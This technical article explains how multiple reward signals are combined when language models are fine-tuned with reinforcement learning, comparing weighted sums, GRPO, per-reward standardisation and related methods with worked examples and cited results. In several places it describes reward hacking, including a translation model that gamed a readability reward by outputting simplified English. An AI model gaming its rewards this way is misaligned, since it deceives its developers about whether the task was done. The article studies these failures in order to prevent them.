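# Combining conflicting reward signals when language models are fine-tuned with reinforcement learning: weights, gates and conflict detection

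## What does it mean for reward signals to conflict?

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning takes place after a language model has learned to predict text. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a score, called the reward, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers used to train assistants mostly on one reward, the output of a second model that estimated which response a person would prefer. They now usually combine several, such as separate scores for correctness, length, layout, helpfulness or safety. These rewards can conflict, with one higher for the first of two responses and another higher for the second, and developers have to decide how training handles such cases.

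Each such number is a reward signal, and the list of all of them for one response is its reward vector. The usual training algorithms need a single number per response, so some rule must turn the vector into one, a step called scalarisation. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* (Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert) describes the choice of rule as a focus of research on reinforcement learning with several objectives. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that once a function S has reduced the vector V to a number, the rest is ordinary training on the single reward S(V). The objection is fair, and it makes the choice of S important. If S gives two responses the same number, training cannot teach the model to prefer one to the other, however different their vectors.

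### The training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. In reinforcement learning, this model is called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. Training repeats four steps. First, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. Second, programs or other models score the responses. Third, the training program converts each score into an advantage, which is how much better the response scored than expected. Fourth, it changes $\theta$ to make the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more probable and those of responses with a negative advantage less probable.

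Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, begin their survey with the quantity that all these methods try to increase, the expected reward over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, and with its gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)],\qquad \nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

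The reward enters the gradient only as a multiplier, so it doesn't have to be differentiable. A pass-or-fail check can serve as the reward, as can a smooth score. Subtracting an expected score from $R$ makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average, which is why training uses advantages.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm, estimates the expected score with a value model, a second network that predicts the remaining reward from an unfinished response. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it requires a lot of extra memory and compute, and it is hard to train when only the finished response receives a score. PPO also clips each update, so once a token's probability has moved a set fraction from its level at sampling time, in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the objective.

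*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did away with the value model. Its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), keeps PPO's clipping but samples $G$ responses to the same prompt, the rollout group, and standardises their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ within the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}.$$

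Every token in response $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. Suppose a group has two right responses, each with a reward of 1, and two wrong ones, each with a reward of 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right responses get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. (Some implementations use $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the standard deviation, which gives ±0.87 and the same order.) When all four are right, every difference from the mean is zero and so is $\sigma$; implementations then set the advantages to zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. A response's advantage therefore depends on the other responses in its group, so the same text can get a positive advantage in a weak group and none in a strong one.

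Training also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before the reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Training maximises $J(\theta)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. PPO pipelines for language models subtract the penalty from the reward of each token, while GRPO subtracts it from the objective, which keeps it out of the advantages. *DeepSeekMath* used $\beta=0.04$. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, used a much weaker penalty, with $\beta=0.001$ and a new reference model every 400 steps.

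Shen and colleagues regard the KL penalty as the standard way to limit reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the designers wanted. But DAPO, a successor of GRPO, drops the penalty because long reasoning training is supposed to move the model far from its starting point, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports GRPO runs with no effective KL penalty. Without the penalty, training depends more on the rewards and on the rule that combines them.

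### Where the rewards come from

Verifiers are programs that compare a final answer with a known solution or run code against tests. Format rules check layout, such as the rule in *DeepSeek-R1* that the model must put its reasoning between two tags. When training the first version of the model, DeepSeek added the format reward to the accuracy reward with equal weight. For qualities that no program can check, developers train reward models on examples of better and worse responses. DeepSeek built one for helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of responses, and one for safety from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. A language model can also act as a judge, following instructions. In the health-advice runs of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, each prompt has a list of weighted criteria, and a judge decides which of them the response meets.

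*Read Before You Use* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, adds a penalty for long answers to a judge's correctness score, which runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The penalty starts when an answer exceeds twice the length of the reference answer and grows steadily to −0.5 at four times the reference length. With a ten-word reference answer, a thirty-word answer loses 0.25 and a forty-word answer loses 0.5. A fully correct answer of forty words therefore scores 0.5, the same as a half-correct answer of twenty words.

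Developers combine such signals because each has gaps. A verifier is precise in its own domain, but a model can learn to pass a test without solving the task. Reward models apply to more tasks, but long training against one tends to produce poor text that scores well, and wordiness or flattery can sway a judge. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), an account of building a company's in-house model, describes a verifier for instruction following that accepted formally valid but poor responses. The developers added a penalty for responses whose reward-model score fell below a threshold, and got their best results when they set the threshold for each prompt to the average score of eight responses from a much larger model. DeepSeek, by contrast, limited its use of reward models. It did not use them for reasoning tasks, and it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of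 the 1,700 steps of its final stage because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking.

Two rewards are enough to show the difficulty. Take a mathematics problem, a verifier that gives 1 for a correct answer, and a rule that gives 1 for staying under 200 tokens. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, train models on this very pair. Let the policy write four responses, one of each possible kind:

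| Response | What it contains | Correct | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | full working, right answer | 1 | 0 |
| B | compact working, right answer | 1 | 1 |
| C | a quick guess, wrong answer | 0 | 1 |
| D | long working, wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

No reasonable rule puts anything above B or below D. The difficulty lies with A and C.

### Three things people call a conflict

Sometimes the prompt itself contains the conflict. *Constraint Decomposition for Multi-Objective Instruction-Following in Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) gives "be concise but comprehensive" as an example of an instruction with a hidden conflict. For *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues built a test set of more direct conflicts, such as an email that must have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. They asked their annotators to revise pairs like "150–200 words" and "brief", because "brief" has no definite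 limit. The checking instructions in *SEIF* (2026) likewise count two requirements as conflicting only if they logically exclude each other, and treat a tight word limit as merely difficult.

By that standard, "concise but comprehensive" is a request for an unspecified compromise rather than a contradiction, as are many ordinary requests. Another of Paunova's examples asks for a quadratic equation to be solved with all steps shown, in under 100 words, at high-school level, which is difficult but possible. When demands do contradict each other, a reward scheme can only determine which one takes priority. He and colleagues think it is better for the model to tell the user about the contradiction and ask how to proceed, but the 2024 and 2025 models they tested seldom did so.

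Rewards can also be incompatible when the prompt is coherent, meaning that no response the model can produce scores high on all of them. Li and colleagues deliberately built such pairs of rewards. In one pair, a program earned the first reward by passing all its tests and the second by finishing within 3 milliseconds, but no correct program for their set of problems ran that fast. The model could therefore earn either reward alone or neither, but never both.

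The usual tool for describing this situation is the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where improving one objective always makes another worse. With B available, B alone makes up the front, since it is at least as good as every other response on both rewards. Without B, the front consists of A and C, because moving from either to the other raises one reward and lowers the other. The same reasoning applies to whole models, with average scores over many prompts in place of single scores. The front doesn't determine which of its points to choose, and Li and colleagues add that a point on it isn't necessarily good, because the rewards are only proxies for what the designers want. For example, if the rewards are for accuracy and speed, a model that immediately gives wrong answers is on the front if every more accurate model is slower.

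Finally, two rewards can be compatible in principle but conflict in the responses the model currently writes, as correctness and brevity often do. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, call accuracy and a length limit "implicitly competing" rewards. The training of DeepSeek's first reasoning model suggests why, since it had no length reward and the model's responses grew longer as its accuracy rose. In the experiments in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, only 0.3% of the responses that Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, gave to held-out mathematics problems before training were both correct and under 200 tokens. One training scheme later raised the share to 33%, so the model could learn to write such responses. But if the initial 0.3% were spread evenly over the prompts, a rollout group of eight would contain one about 2% of the time, and a response like B cannot be reinforced in a group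 where it never appears.

*GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines conflict at the level of the single response. If each reward is standardised separately within the group of four, A has an advantage of +1 for correctness and −1 for brevity, and C has the reverse. B has +1 on both and D has −1 on both. When a training program adds advantages of opposite sign, they cancel, so it treats a response that is excellent in one respect and bad in another like an average one. By this definition A and C are conflicted, even though B shows that the two rewards are compatible.

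The conflict between rewards can also change during training. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, code, instruction following and writing together, and compared each task's main reward with its secondary rewards at every step. Over the first 20 steps, the main and secondary rewards agreed closely on mathematics, code and instruction following, with a cosine of at least 0.75 (1 means the same pattern within a group, 0 no relation). On writing, where the secondary rewards were a length rule and a reward model, the part of their signal that ran against the main reward's ordering grew to more than half. Some of the early agreement comes from the design, since a response that failed on the main reward could not score higher on a secondary one, and a wrong mathematics answer got zero on both. The design does not explain the change on writing. A designer who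 checks two rewards against each other before training may therefore find that they agree and still meet a conflict later.

It can be hard to tell from a training log alone whether rewards are incompatible or only oppose each other for now, because in both cases one score rises while another falls. *DeepSeek-R1* contains an example. The model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. The model's performance dropped slightly, and the developers accepted the loss for the sake of readability. Perhaps mixing languages helps the model reason, and the loss was unavoidable. Or perhaps combining the rewards differently would have avoided it. The designer has to choose a trade-off between incompatible rewards, but a better training scheme may resolve a temporary conflict.

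### How should A and C rank?

Designers rarely consider their rewards equally important. The primary reward is the one that should take precedence, normally because it measures success at the task itself. An auxiliary reward should only refine how the model achieves that success. In the mathematics example, correctness is primary and brevity is auxiliary. The reward vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ only in the order of their entries and don't show which reward matters more, so the rule that combines the rewards has to set the priority.

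Someone who wants correct answers will rank A above C, but that doesn't settle how large the gap should be or whether it should depend on the other answers in the group. It also doesn't settle whether C should get any credit over D, since being brief hardly makes a wrong answer more useful.

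## What can a fixed weighted sum express, and how does normalisation change it?

Most designers settle the ranking of A and C by choosing a constant weight for each reward and adding up. With rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$, the training score of a response is

$$S(r)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k r_k .$$

This is the fixed weighted sum, or linear scalarisation. Each weight $w_k$ sets how much one unit of the reward $r_k$ adds to the total $S$. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mine that yields several minerals. If $r_k$ is the number of kilos of one mineral and $w_k$ is its price per kilo, $S$ is the value of everything the mine produces. In the mathematics example, with weights of 1 for correctness and 0.25 for brevity, A scores 1, B 1.25, C 0.25 and D 0.

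The weighted sum is popular partly because an algorithm built for one reward works on it unchanged, since the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning under uncertainty, describes weighted sums (linear scalarisations) as "by far the most popular" choice for decision problems with several objectives. Liu and colleagues observe that developers of language models also generally add up the rewards and apply GRPO to the total. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) add seven rewards when they train models to write code, with weights from 0.05 for correct layout to 0.60 for passing every test.

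Weights need to be chosen with care because a secondary score can reverse the ranking set by the main one. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a paper on agents that search for information, adds 0.25 times a score for retrieval progress to the answer's F1 score, which measures overlap with a reference answer. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so an answer with an F1 of 1 always outranks one with an F1 of 0, whatever their retrieval scores. But the bonus can reverse smaller differences in F1. An answer with an F1 of 0.5 and complete retrieval scores 0.75, while an answer with an F1 of 0.7 and no retrieval progress scores only 0.70. Before training with the bonus, the researchers tried several weights on 3,840 saved responses, in groups of five, and counted how often the bonus reversed the order of two responses or the sign of an advantage.

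### Outcomes that no weights select

Suppose a model can give three responses to a prompt, with reward vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). With weights $w$ and $1-w$, they score $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so no choice of weights gives the balanced response the highest score. Yet it is on the Pareto front, because each of the other two is worse on one reward.

In a plot of the two rewards, responses with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. The point (0.4, 0.4) is below the line that joins (1, 0) to (0, 1), in a dent called a non-convex part of the front. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* that no weighted sum can select an outcome there. A response worth (0.6, 0.6) would be above the line, and any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

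People may well want the outcome in the dent. In a version of the mining example by Roijers and colleagues, the owner can send the equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with the other, or a poorer site with both. The owner prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies two clients, but if that site is poor enough, no prices for the two minerals would make it the most valuable choice.

However, a model that chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1) with equal probability averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.4, 0.4) on both rewards. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that, in decision problems with finitely many states and actions, randomising fills in the dents in the Pareto front, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum with positive weights. The proof does not carry over to policies that must always act the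 same way in the same situation. Language models draw their tokens at random, so in principle they can mix responses in this way.

The reply holds if only average rewards matter, but each user reads a single response. If the two rewards are accuracy and readability, the coin-tossing model gives every user either an accurate text that is hard to follow or a readable one that is wrong. The weighted sum's limitation therefore matters when every response has to balance both rewards.

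Even where averages are enough, weights give poor control over the mixture. With equal weights, (1, 0), (0, 1) and every mixture of the two score 0.5, so the reward doesn't favour an even split. If $w$ is slightly above 0.5, the best policy always produces (1, 0), and if it is slightly below, the best policy always produces (0, 1). Qiu and colleagues point out this problem and recommend a different scalarisation, in which each choice of weights determines one compromise.

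### Scoring a response by its worst shortfall

That alternative is Tchebycheff scalarisation. It measures how far each reward falls short of an ideal value $z_k$, multiplies by the weight and keeps only the largest result, which training then tries to make small. Lin and colleagues propose a smooth version with a parameter $\mu$:

$$T(r)=\max_k\, w_k(z_k-r_k),\qquad T_\mu(r)=\mu\log\sum_{k}\exp\!\left(\frac{w_k(z_k-r_k)}{\mu}\right).$$

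With ideal values of 1 and weights of 0.5, the responses (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a worst weighted shortfall of 0.5, while (0.4, 0.4) has one of 0.3 and is preferred. Improving the reward that is already better doesn't change $T$, which depends only on the worst shortfall. Lin and colleagues smooth the maximum because it has a kink wherever a different objective becomes the worst, and kinks slow gradient descent. Coming within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum then takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps in the worst case, compared with $1/\varepsilon$ for a smooth convex function.

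The smoothing must stay small. With $\mu=0.1$, the balanced response still wins, scoring 0.37 against 0.50 (lower is better). With $\mu=1$, it loses, scoring 0.993 against 0.974, because a heavily smoothed maximum behaves much like an ordinary sum.

The result also depends on whether the designer applies the formula before or after averaging. Applying $T$ to the average reward vector gives the coin toss a score of 0.25, which beats the balanced response. Applying $T$ to each response and averaging the results during training gives it 0.5, which loses. The weighted sum gives the same answer either way, but Roijers and colleagues show that a non-linear rule in general does not. A designer who wants every response to be balanced therefore has to score each response separately. Smoothing is then less important, since the reward needn't be differentiable.

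The rule works less well with pass-or-fail rewards. With equal weights, A, C and D all have a worst shortfall of 0.5, so failing on one reward is as bad as failing on both. Weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for brevity work better, giving a worst shortfall of 0 for B, 0.2 for A, and 0.8 for both C and D. This ranking suits someone who sees no value in a short wrong answer. No weighted sum can produce it, because any positive weight on brevity puts C above D.

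The weighted sum can still be a reasonable choice in practice. Lin and colleagues themselves cite several studies of deep networks trained on many tasks, in which methods that recompute a compromise between the tasks' gradients at every step did not clearly beat a well-tuned fixed weighting, or even a random one.

### The dispute over scalar rewards

The limits of weighted sums also came up in a debate over whether a single number can serve as the goal of an intelligent system. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver and three other researchers proposed that maximising one reward could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. They argued that having several objectives poses no special difficulty, because a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of them.

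Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted sums cannot reach outcomes in the concave parts of the Pareto front. They added that no single number can represent a strict priority, in which any gain on one objective outweighs every possible gain on another. They also argued that an agent which keeps its rewards separate can adapt quickly when its goals change, because it has already learned how its actions affect each objective. Building a general intelligence around one scalar reward, in their view, carries unacceptable risks of unsafe behaviour.

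Whether a fixed weighted sum can enforce strict priority depends on the kind of primary reward. If correctness is pass-or-fail, a weight below 1 on brevity ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. If the primary reward is continuous, as in the F1 example, no positive weight on brevity can guarantee priority, because the brevity bonus can always outweigh a small enough improvement in the answer.

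Part of the dispute does not apply to language models, because the designer can compute the training score with a non-linear rule. The argument for also keeping the vector is practical. The reader who told Smith and colleagues that $S(V)$ is just another single reward also said that people can inspect the separate scores and change the rule that combines them while the system is running, neither of which a single function allows.

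### Equal weights in a rollout group

If correctness and brevity both have a weight of 1, the four responses A, B, C and D score 1, 2, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation 0.71, so their GRPO advantages are 0, 1.41, 0 and −1.41. Training makes B more probable and D less probable, but it doesn't distinguish between A and C, even though one is a correct answer with full working and the other is a quick wrong guess.

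*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper on image captions, proves that GRPO also ties responses with equal totals in this way when the rewards are continuous.

Unequal weights break the tie. With 0.25 on brevity, the advantages become 0.73, 1.21, −0.73 and −1.21, and A is clearly ahead of C. But a reward's influence depends on its scale as well as its weight. Smith and colleagues list this among the basic problems of using several objectives, because one reward will dominate the others unless someone puts them all on comparable scales.

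Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out how this happens in GRPO. Let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of reward $k$ and $\sigma$ that of the total. For a very large group, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_k,A)=\frac{\sigma_k^2+\sum_{j\neq k}\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,r_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_k},$$

where the covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,r_j)$ is positive if the two rewards tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. If the rewards are unrelated, the formula reduces to $\sigma_k/\sigma$. Take two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their total has a standard deviation of 5.1, so the advantage has a correlation of 0.98 with the widely varying reward and only 0.20 with the other, even though their nominal weights are equal.

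A wide spread doesn't make a reward more informative. In one experiment, Ichihara and colleagues simulated a choice among 50 actions with three rewards that differed mainly in how noisy they were. GRPO followed the noisiest reward and learned the other two slowly or not at all.

They trained small language models to translate English into Japanese with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for readability. The readability score varied more within the groups. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually it returned simplified English instead of Japanese. Its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A judge model preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 36% of the time. In the Chinese version of the experiment, the share of outputs in another language rose from 15% to 69%.

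### Standardising each reward first

The dominance arises when the rewards are added. Dividing the total by its standard deviation afterwards scales every reward's contribution by the same factor, so it can't restore a balance within the group. It does change how strongly one group counts relative to another, and Liu and colleagues show the drawback using the smallest possible case.

Normalisation can give a response that earns two rewards the same advantage as one that earns a single reward. In a group of two responses with two pass-or-fail rewards, if one response earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −1 and +1. If the better response earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −1 and +1. (The paper has ±0.71 because it divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation.)

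Their remedy, GDPO, standardises each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\frac{r_{i,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $r_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th reward of response $i$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are that reward's mean and standard deviation in the group. The totals of 0 and 1 still lead to advantages of −1 and +1, but 0 and 2 now lead to −2 and +2. A further standardisation over the whole training batch keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds more rewards. Ichihara and colleagues had published the same sum of standardised rewards some months earlier as MO-GRPO, without weights or the batch step, in order to stop widely varying rewards from dominating. If the rewards are unrelated, each then has the same correlation with the advantage, $1/\sqrt{K}$.

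The remedy does not help with A and C, because the standardised rewards within each of these two responses have opposite signs and cancel. The sums for the four responses are 0, 2, 0 and −2.

When two pass-or-fail rewards add up to 1 for every response, their standardised values are exact opposites. With equal weights these values cancel, so Liu and colleagues' method can't recover a signal from three responses where two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, though they suggest it can.

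Standardising each reward separately can even put C ahead of A. If a share $p$ of the group passes a reward, passing rather than failing it raises a response's advantage by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This gap is 2 when half the group passes and 3.02 when one response in eight does, so a reward counts for more when nearly all the responses get the same result on it. Suppose a group of eight has four answers that are right but long, one that is wrong but short, and three that are wrong and long. Under plain GRPO with equal weights, the right answers and the short wrong answer tie, with an advantage of 0.77 each. Under per-reward standardisation, the right answers get 0.62 and the short wrong answer gets 1.65.

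A group like this is quite likely early in training, when short responses are rare. The rule equalises the influence of the rewards over the group as a whole, but it does not give priority to the reward that matters more.

### What the experiments found

Standardising each reward separately largely prevented the failures in the translation experiments. Llama's accuracy and readability both rose slightly above their starting values, to 0.66 and 0.69, and 69% of the time the judge preferred its translations to those of the untrained model. In the Chinese version, outputs in the wrong language fell to 6%, compared with 15% for the untrained model.

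Two further comparisons by Ichihara and colleagues suggest that simpler fixes work nearly as well as their method. Adding a large penalty for any output that wasn't in Chinese to plain GRPO cut the wrong-language share to 1.2% and raised the judge's preference rate from 33% to 72%, close to the 74% for their method with the same penalty. Standardising each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated once on older translation data, also worked almost as well as standardising within each group. They conclude that what matters is a reasonable scale. However, these statistics differ between domains, so using fixed values can make training unstable.

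When two rewards really oppose each other, giving them equal influence may leave the model almost unchanged. In an instruction-following test, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to favour long answers with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised a small Qwen model's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. Their own method left both scores close to their starting values, at 5.51 and 0.44. They regard staying near the starting model as the best outcome in such a case, but it would disappoint a designer who wanted progress on either objective.

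Liu and colleagues ran their main comparison on tool calling, in which a model calls external programs with the right names and parameters. The reward for correctness ranged from −3 to 3, and the reward for correct formatting was 0 or 1. They trained each model five times with each method and averaged the results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 17.9% before training to 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and its share of correctly formatted outputs was 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. The gap was smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model, which reached 39.2% accuracy and 81.6% correct formatting with GRPO, and 40.9% and 82.2% with GDPO.

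Liu and colleagues also tested a simpler fix that some developers use, subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In the two-response case, this does separate totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2. On tool calling, however, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 29.3% accuracy and 0% correct format over five runs. They attributed the failure to unstable training. The scales of the rewards probably contributed. When two equally correct responses differ only in format, GRPO's division gives them advantages of −1 and +1. Without the division, the advantages are −0.5 and +0.5, while a difference in correctness in another group can produce −3 and +3.

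The mathematics experiments used the same kind of rewards as the running example, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The results on AIME, a hard competition, show the trade-off most clearly:

| Model | Accuracy: untrained / GRPO / GDPO | Over 4,000 tokens: untrained / GRPO / GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 23.1% / 29.4% | 91.5% / 10.8% / 6.5% |
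| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 50.2% / 53.1% | 85.6% / 2.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 54.6% / 56.9% | 71.3% / 2.5% / 0.1% |

Liu and colleagues found that GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, but with either method, all three models were less accurate on AIME after training than before. Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all fifteen comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower by less than one percentage point in four.

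When the smallest model was trained, both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered under both, more so under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. Lowering the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, so Liu and colleagues tried giving the length reward only for correct answers.

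When they trained a model to write code with three rewards, for passing tests, staying short and avoiding crashes, the programs produced with GRPO and GDPO passed about the same share of tests. GDPO's programs crashed less often on all four benchmarks, by 0.7 to 2 percentage points, and fewer of its responses exceeded the length limit. Ye and colleagues also found that standardising each reward separately worked better than plain GRPO for image captions, where the rewards for precision, coverage and style are continuous.

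### Replacing covariances with correlations

Hu and colleagues leave the sum alone and change only what GRPO divides it by. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts:

$$\sigma^2=\sum_{k}\sum_{l}\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,r_l).$$

When rewards tend to rise together, $\sigma$ is larger, so GRPO shrinks the group's advantages. This is useful because overlapping rewards shouldn't count twice. But a reward on a large scale can dominate $\sigma$. In an example with three rewards, two are near-duplicates on small scales, and the third, on a large scale, accounts for 91% of the variance.

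CorrGRPO therefore replaces each covariance with the correlation $\rho_{kl}$, which always lies between −1 and 1:

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_k (r_{i,k}-\mu_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k}\sum_{l}\rho_{kl}}}.$$

The rewards here already include the designer's weights. The numerator is the same as in GRPO, so the method multiplies all the advantages in a group by one positive number. This can make the group count for more or less, but it can't reorder the responses or separate two that tie. Correctness and brevity have zero correlation among A, B, C and D, so the denominator is $\sqrt{2}$ and the advantages are 0, 0.71, 0 and −0.71. A large-scale reward also still dominates the ranking within the group, because the numerator adds the rewards without rescaling them.

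The formula can produce very large advantages when rewards conflict completely. Suppose a group contains one response like A and one like C, with a weight of 0.5 on brevity. The totals are 1 and 0.5, and GRPO gives advantages of +1 and −1. The correlation between the two rewards is −1, so the sum under the square root is zero. The code that Hu and colleagues describe adds one millionth to that sum to avoid dividing by zero, which would make the advantages +250 and −250.

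Their coding experiments are very different from that situation. Most of the seven rewards depend on one another, since a program must be valid to compile, compile to run, and run to pass the tests, so the rewards tend to rise together. Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Averaged over four benchmarks, models trained with CorrGRPO solved a larger share of problems than those trained with GRPO at every size, by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points. The largest model solved 55 of 228 held-out LeetCode problems with CorrGRPO, 36 with GRPO and 37 with GDPO. The experiments also tested GDPO independently, and its average was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest.

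CorrGRPO raised three models' overall averages on tool calling by 1.8 to 2.7 points over GRPO. In a third set of experiments, which comes closer to a real conflict, an agent had to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the data it read. It received one reward for finishing the task and another for resisting the attack. An agent can earn the security reward by doing nothing, but that leaves the task unfinished.

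Hu and colleagues combined the two outcomes into a joint score. On test cases from the training environment, this score rose from 60% to 90% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 84% to 86% for a 7-billion-parameter model. It fell from 80.3% to 79.6% for Qwen3-8B. Only 21 of the 411 test cases were free of attacks, so the figures for ordinary usefulness in that environment are rough. On a separate benchmark with 400 pairs of clean and attacked cases, CorrGRPO's joint score was higher for all three models. The 7-billion-parameter model gained most. GRPO lowered its score from 42% to 31%, while CorrGRPO raised it to 48%.

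Combining CorrGRPO with GDPO replaces the covariances in GDPO's final batch step with correlations. GDPO has already put the rewards on similar scales by then, so the correlations have little left to correct. For the largest coding model, adding CorrGRPO to GDPO lowered the average over the four benchmarks from 48.9% to 48.2%.

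## Why can one objective get worse while the total reward rises?

All three models in Liu and colleagues' length experiments became less accurate on AIME while learning to write shorter answers. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) use the term "cross-objective interference" for this pattern, where training on the combined reward improves one objective while another gets worse. They derive a formula for how a small training step affects each objective and compare it with a large set of training runs.

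The total reward can rise while one objective gets worse if gains on the other objectives outweigh the loss. For example, if a model's average correctness falls from 0.9 to 0.8 while its average brevity rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the unweighted total rises from 1.4 to 1.7. It is less obvious why training would give up correctness when a response that is both correct and short scores higher than any other.

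### The effect of one training step

Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model currently writes response $y$ to some prompt, and let $s(y)$ be the combined score of that response. Lu and Jiang consider an idealised update that maximises the expected score minus a KL penalty for moving away from the current model. With a small step size $\eta$, the new probabilities are

$$p_{\text{new}}(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')\,e^{\eta s(y')}}\approx p(y)\big[1+\eta\,(s(y)-\bar s)\big],$$

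where $\bar s$ is the average score. Responses that score above average become more probable and the others less probable, in proportion to their distance from the average. Multiplying the change in each probability by the response's reward $r_m(y)$ on objective $m$, and adding up over all responses, gives the change in that objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[r_m]-\mathbb{E}[r_m]\approx\eta\sum_y p(y)\,r_m(y)\,(s(y)-\bar s)=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s).$$

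Under the covariance law, an objective improves if responses that do well on it also tend to have high combined scores, and it gets worse if they tend to have low ones. When training uses many prompts, whether the objective improves or gets worse depends on the covariance between its score and the combined score, averaged over the prompts.

If a reward is pass-or-fail and a share $q$ of responses pass, the covariance equals $q(1-q)$ times the difference in average combined score between passing and failing responses. Accuracy therefore rises if correct answers have a higher average combined score than wrong ones.

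If the combined score is a fixed weighted sum, its covariance with a reward splits into parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,S)=w_m\mathrm{Var}(r_m)+\sum_{k\neq m}w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,r_k).$$

(With equal weights, this is the numerator of the correlation that Ichihara and colleagues derived for GRPO.) The variance term comes from the objective's own reward and is never negative. Each of the other terms is negative if its reward tends to be high when $r_m$ is low. The objective gets worse when these negative terms outweigh the variance term.

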